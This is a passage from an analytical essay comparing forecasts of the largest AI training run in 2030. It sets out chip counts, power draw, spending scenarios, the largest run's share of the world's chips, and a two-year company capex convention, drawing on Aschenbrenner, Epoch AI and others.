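Aschenbrenner's cluster needs more power mainly because it has six times as many chips. Precision accounts for a factor of 2 in the chip count, the shorter run for 2.4 and lower utilisation for 1.3. Each of its chips also draws more than twice as much power. Aschenbrenner saw only limited room for better efficiency and expected the share of power going to cooling, networking and storage to persist. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030.

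The shares of power are nearly the same, 20 and 21 percent, but that doesn't mean the forecasters agreed about how a developer would divide its resources. Their forecasts of total AI power differ by a factor of 16, and the shares differ by a factor of five when the denominator is the number of chips. Epoch AI's chip and power forecasts are also inconsistent with each other, because 385 million H100-equivalents at 425 watts would need about 160 gigawatts, over five times the 30 it expected for American data centres. A reader in 2024 could have found both 4 and 20 percent in the same analysis as the trend run's share of the world's computing power.

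In the 2030 scenario above, Aschenbrenner's 100 million chips are 10 percent of the stock and perform 4e29 FLOP in four months. Epoch AI's 16 million chips are 1.6 percent of the stock and perform 7e28 FLOP in the same time. On these common terms, the first run uses about six times as much compute as the second, though each forecast gives 2e29 FLOP under its own assumptions.

The two forecasts reach similar FLOP totals because both extend the growth of training compute from a recent large run, one at 3.2-fold a year from GPT-4 in 2022 and the other at fourfold a year from the largest runs of 2024. This holds however the forecasters expect the world to supply the chips. The share is then whatever value makes the rest of the forecast fit the FLOP total.

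In a separate study of power demand, Epoch AI concluded that the largest runs of 2030 would likely draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 100-gigawatt cluster is about six times the top of that range. If AI as a whole draws the 425 gigawatts that 1 billion H100-equivalents would need, a run of 4 to 16 gigawatts would use 1 to 4 percent of the total. That range includes the shares measured for actual runs but is below Dean's 5 percent.

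### Three budgets for the largest run

A forecaster can also start from spending. Epoch AI's projection of model counts has three scenarios for the cost of the hardware used in the largest training run of 2030. This covers chips, servers, switches and cables, but not buildings or power. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and spending levels off at $30 billion. In the median scenario, the training trend continues at 4.6-fold a year and spending reaches $200 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. The researchers asked 13 Epoch AI staff for forecasts in March 2025 and chose median and extreme paths that roughly matched those forecasts.

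Converting these budgets into shares requires a price per H100-equivalent. The projection starts from a 2023 price of $24,000 to $48,000 for an H100, including its portion of server and networking costs. With computing power per dollar improving about 1.3-fold a year, an H100-equivalent would cost about $6,000 by the start of 2030.

| Scenario | Largest cluster | H100-equivalents | Share of 1 billion | Training compute in four months |
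|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 5 million | 0.5% | 2e28 |
| Median | $200 billion | 32 million | 3% | 1.4e29 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 160 million | 16% | 7e29 |

The median scenario agrees with measured shares and with the 3 percent implied by the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, but it grows more slowly than the trend it is meant to extend. Epoch AI says that spending on the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year, and its projection starts from $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. Threefold growth for five years would give about $730 billion. Reaching $200 billion takes 2.3-fold growth a year, so the projection already includes some slowdown.

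The shares in the table hold the world's stock at 1 billion, but if a $1 trillion cluster were built, the world would also have more chips. Epoch AI also estimated the total, mainly to check whether there would be enough power. In its median scenario, all training in 2030 uses about five times the compute of the largest run and draws about 50 of the roughly 100 gigawatts used for all AI. At 425 watts each, 100 gigawatts would power about 235 million H100-equivalents, so the largest cluster, still 32 million, would be 14 percent of the stock instead of 3 percent.

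In the aggressive scenario, training would draw about 700 gigawatts, 14 times as much as in the median one, while the largest cluster would cost only five times as much. The largest run's share of all training compute is therefore about a fourteenth, compared with about a fifth in the median scenario. The share is smaller because Epoch AI expects more than 50 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in the aggressive scenario, compared with 11 in the median and 3 in the conservative one. In these scenarios, more money comes with more competitors, so the share shrinks as the total grows, whereas Dean forecasts that growth will concentrate compute in a few leading companies.

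If Epoch AI is right about this link, the range of plausible training compute is narrower than it would be if any share could occur with any total. But the researchers chose the combinations to produce the lowest and highest counts of models, and they say that low investment together with high concentration is not necessarily likely. A boom in which two labs outgrow everyone else would have both a large total and a large share.

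Epoch AI first budgeted $300 billion for the largest cluster in its median scenario and $2 trillion in its aggressive one. It cut these figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion after concluding that the electricity needed for all the models in 2030 would be unreasonably high. This is a practical check on the share, because if the largest run gets a fifth of all training compute, a larger run implies more total training compute and therefore more electricity.

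The projection puts the uncertainty about investment in 2030 at about 300-fold, compared with 3- to 10-fold for hardware efficiency and run length. The 300 is hard to account for, because the scenarios range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. With either number, spending on the largest run is the most uncertain input. That spending is total investment multiplied by the fraction that goes into one cluster.

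The first model above 1e28 FLOP arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one. The aggressive and conservative dates are only two years apart, despite a 33-fold difference in the final budget, because the scenarios start from the same clusters and diverge gradually.

### One company's budget over two years

Some forecasters avoid the share by starting from what a single company can spend. In a forum discussion of how fast training might scale after 2030, one commenter assumed that a training system can use two years of a company's capex, since Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years. The commenter put the largest projects of 2027 to 2029 at about $140 billion. Two years of that is $280 billion, which would buy about 28 million H100-equivalents at the $10,000 each implied by the cluster projected in *AI in 2030*. That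 is about 3 percent of a stock of 1 billion.

The $140 billion figure already looks low, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend an average of more than $180 billion each in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Two years of spending at $180 billion a year would bring the share to about 3.6 percent. If that budget grew by half each year from 2026, it would reach roughly $900 billion in 2030, and spending in 2029 and 2030 combined would buy about 15 percent of the stock. It is unclear whether a company could find that much money, since three of the four already have negative free cash flow.

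The two-year convention lowers Aschenbrenner's combined share only from 8 percent to 7. Spreading the cluster's cost over 2029 and 2030 reduces the capital share from 12.5 percent to about 8. But two years of purchases make up 86 percent of a stock that grows 2.7-fold a year, compared with 63 percent for one year, which offsets most of that drop.

For a company, the convention makes a larger difference. If a company accounts for 10 percent of the world's purchases and puts one year of them into a single system, that system holds 6.3 percent of the stock. Putting in two years of purchases raises this to 8.6 percent and leaves the company with only its oldest chips, about 14 percent of its fleet, for customers and experiments. The system would then hold about 86 percent of the company's fleet, while Meta's 100,000-chip cluster of late 2024 held about 15 percent of the company's AI compute.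 The two-year rule is better read as an upper limit on what a company could build than as a forecast of what it will use for one run.

The same commenter doubted that a company's fraction of the global chip market means much, since its budget and the world's chip output are largely unrelated unless the fraction becomes extreme. That objection is fair for forecasts at the low end, because a lab that can pay for 30 million chips will get about the same run whether the rest of the world has 600 million or 1 billion. It is weaker when the fraction is larger. A run on the 26 percent share would need 260 million chips in the common picture, more than four times Dean's estimate of total chip production in 2027, and the developer would have to outbid cloud companies and rival labs for them. At that scale the world's chip output limits the run as much as the developer's budget does.
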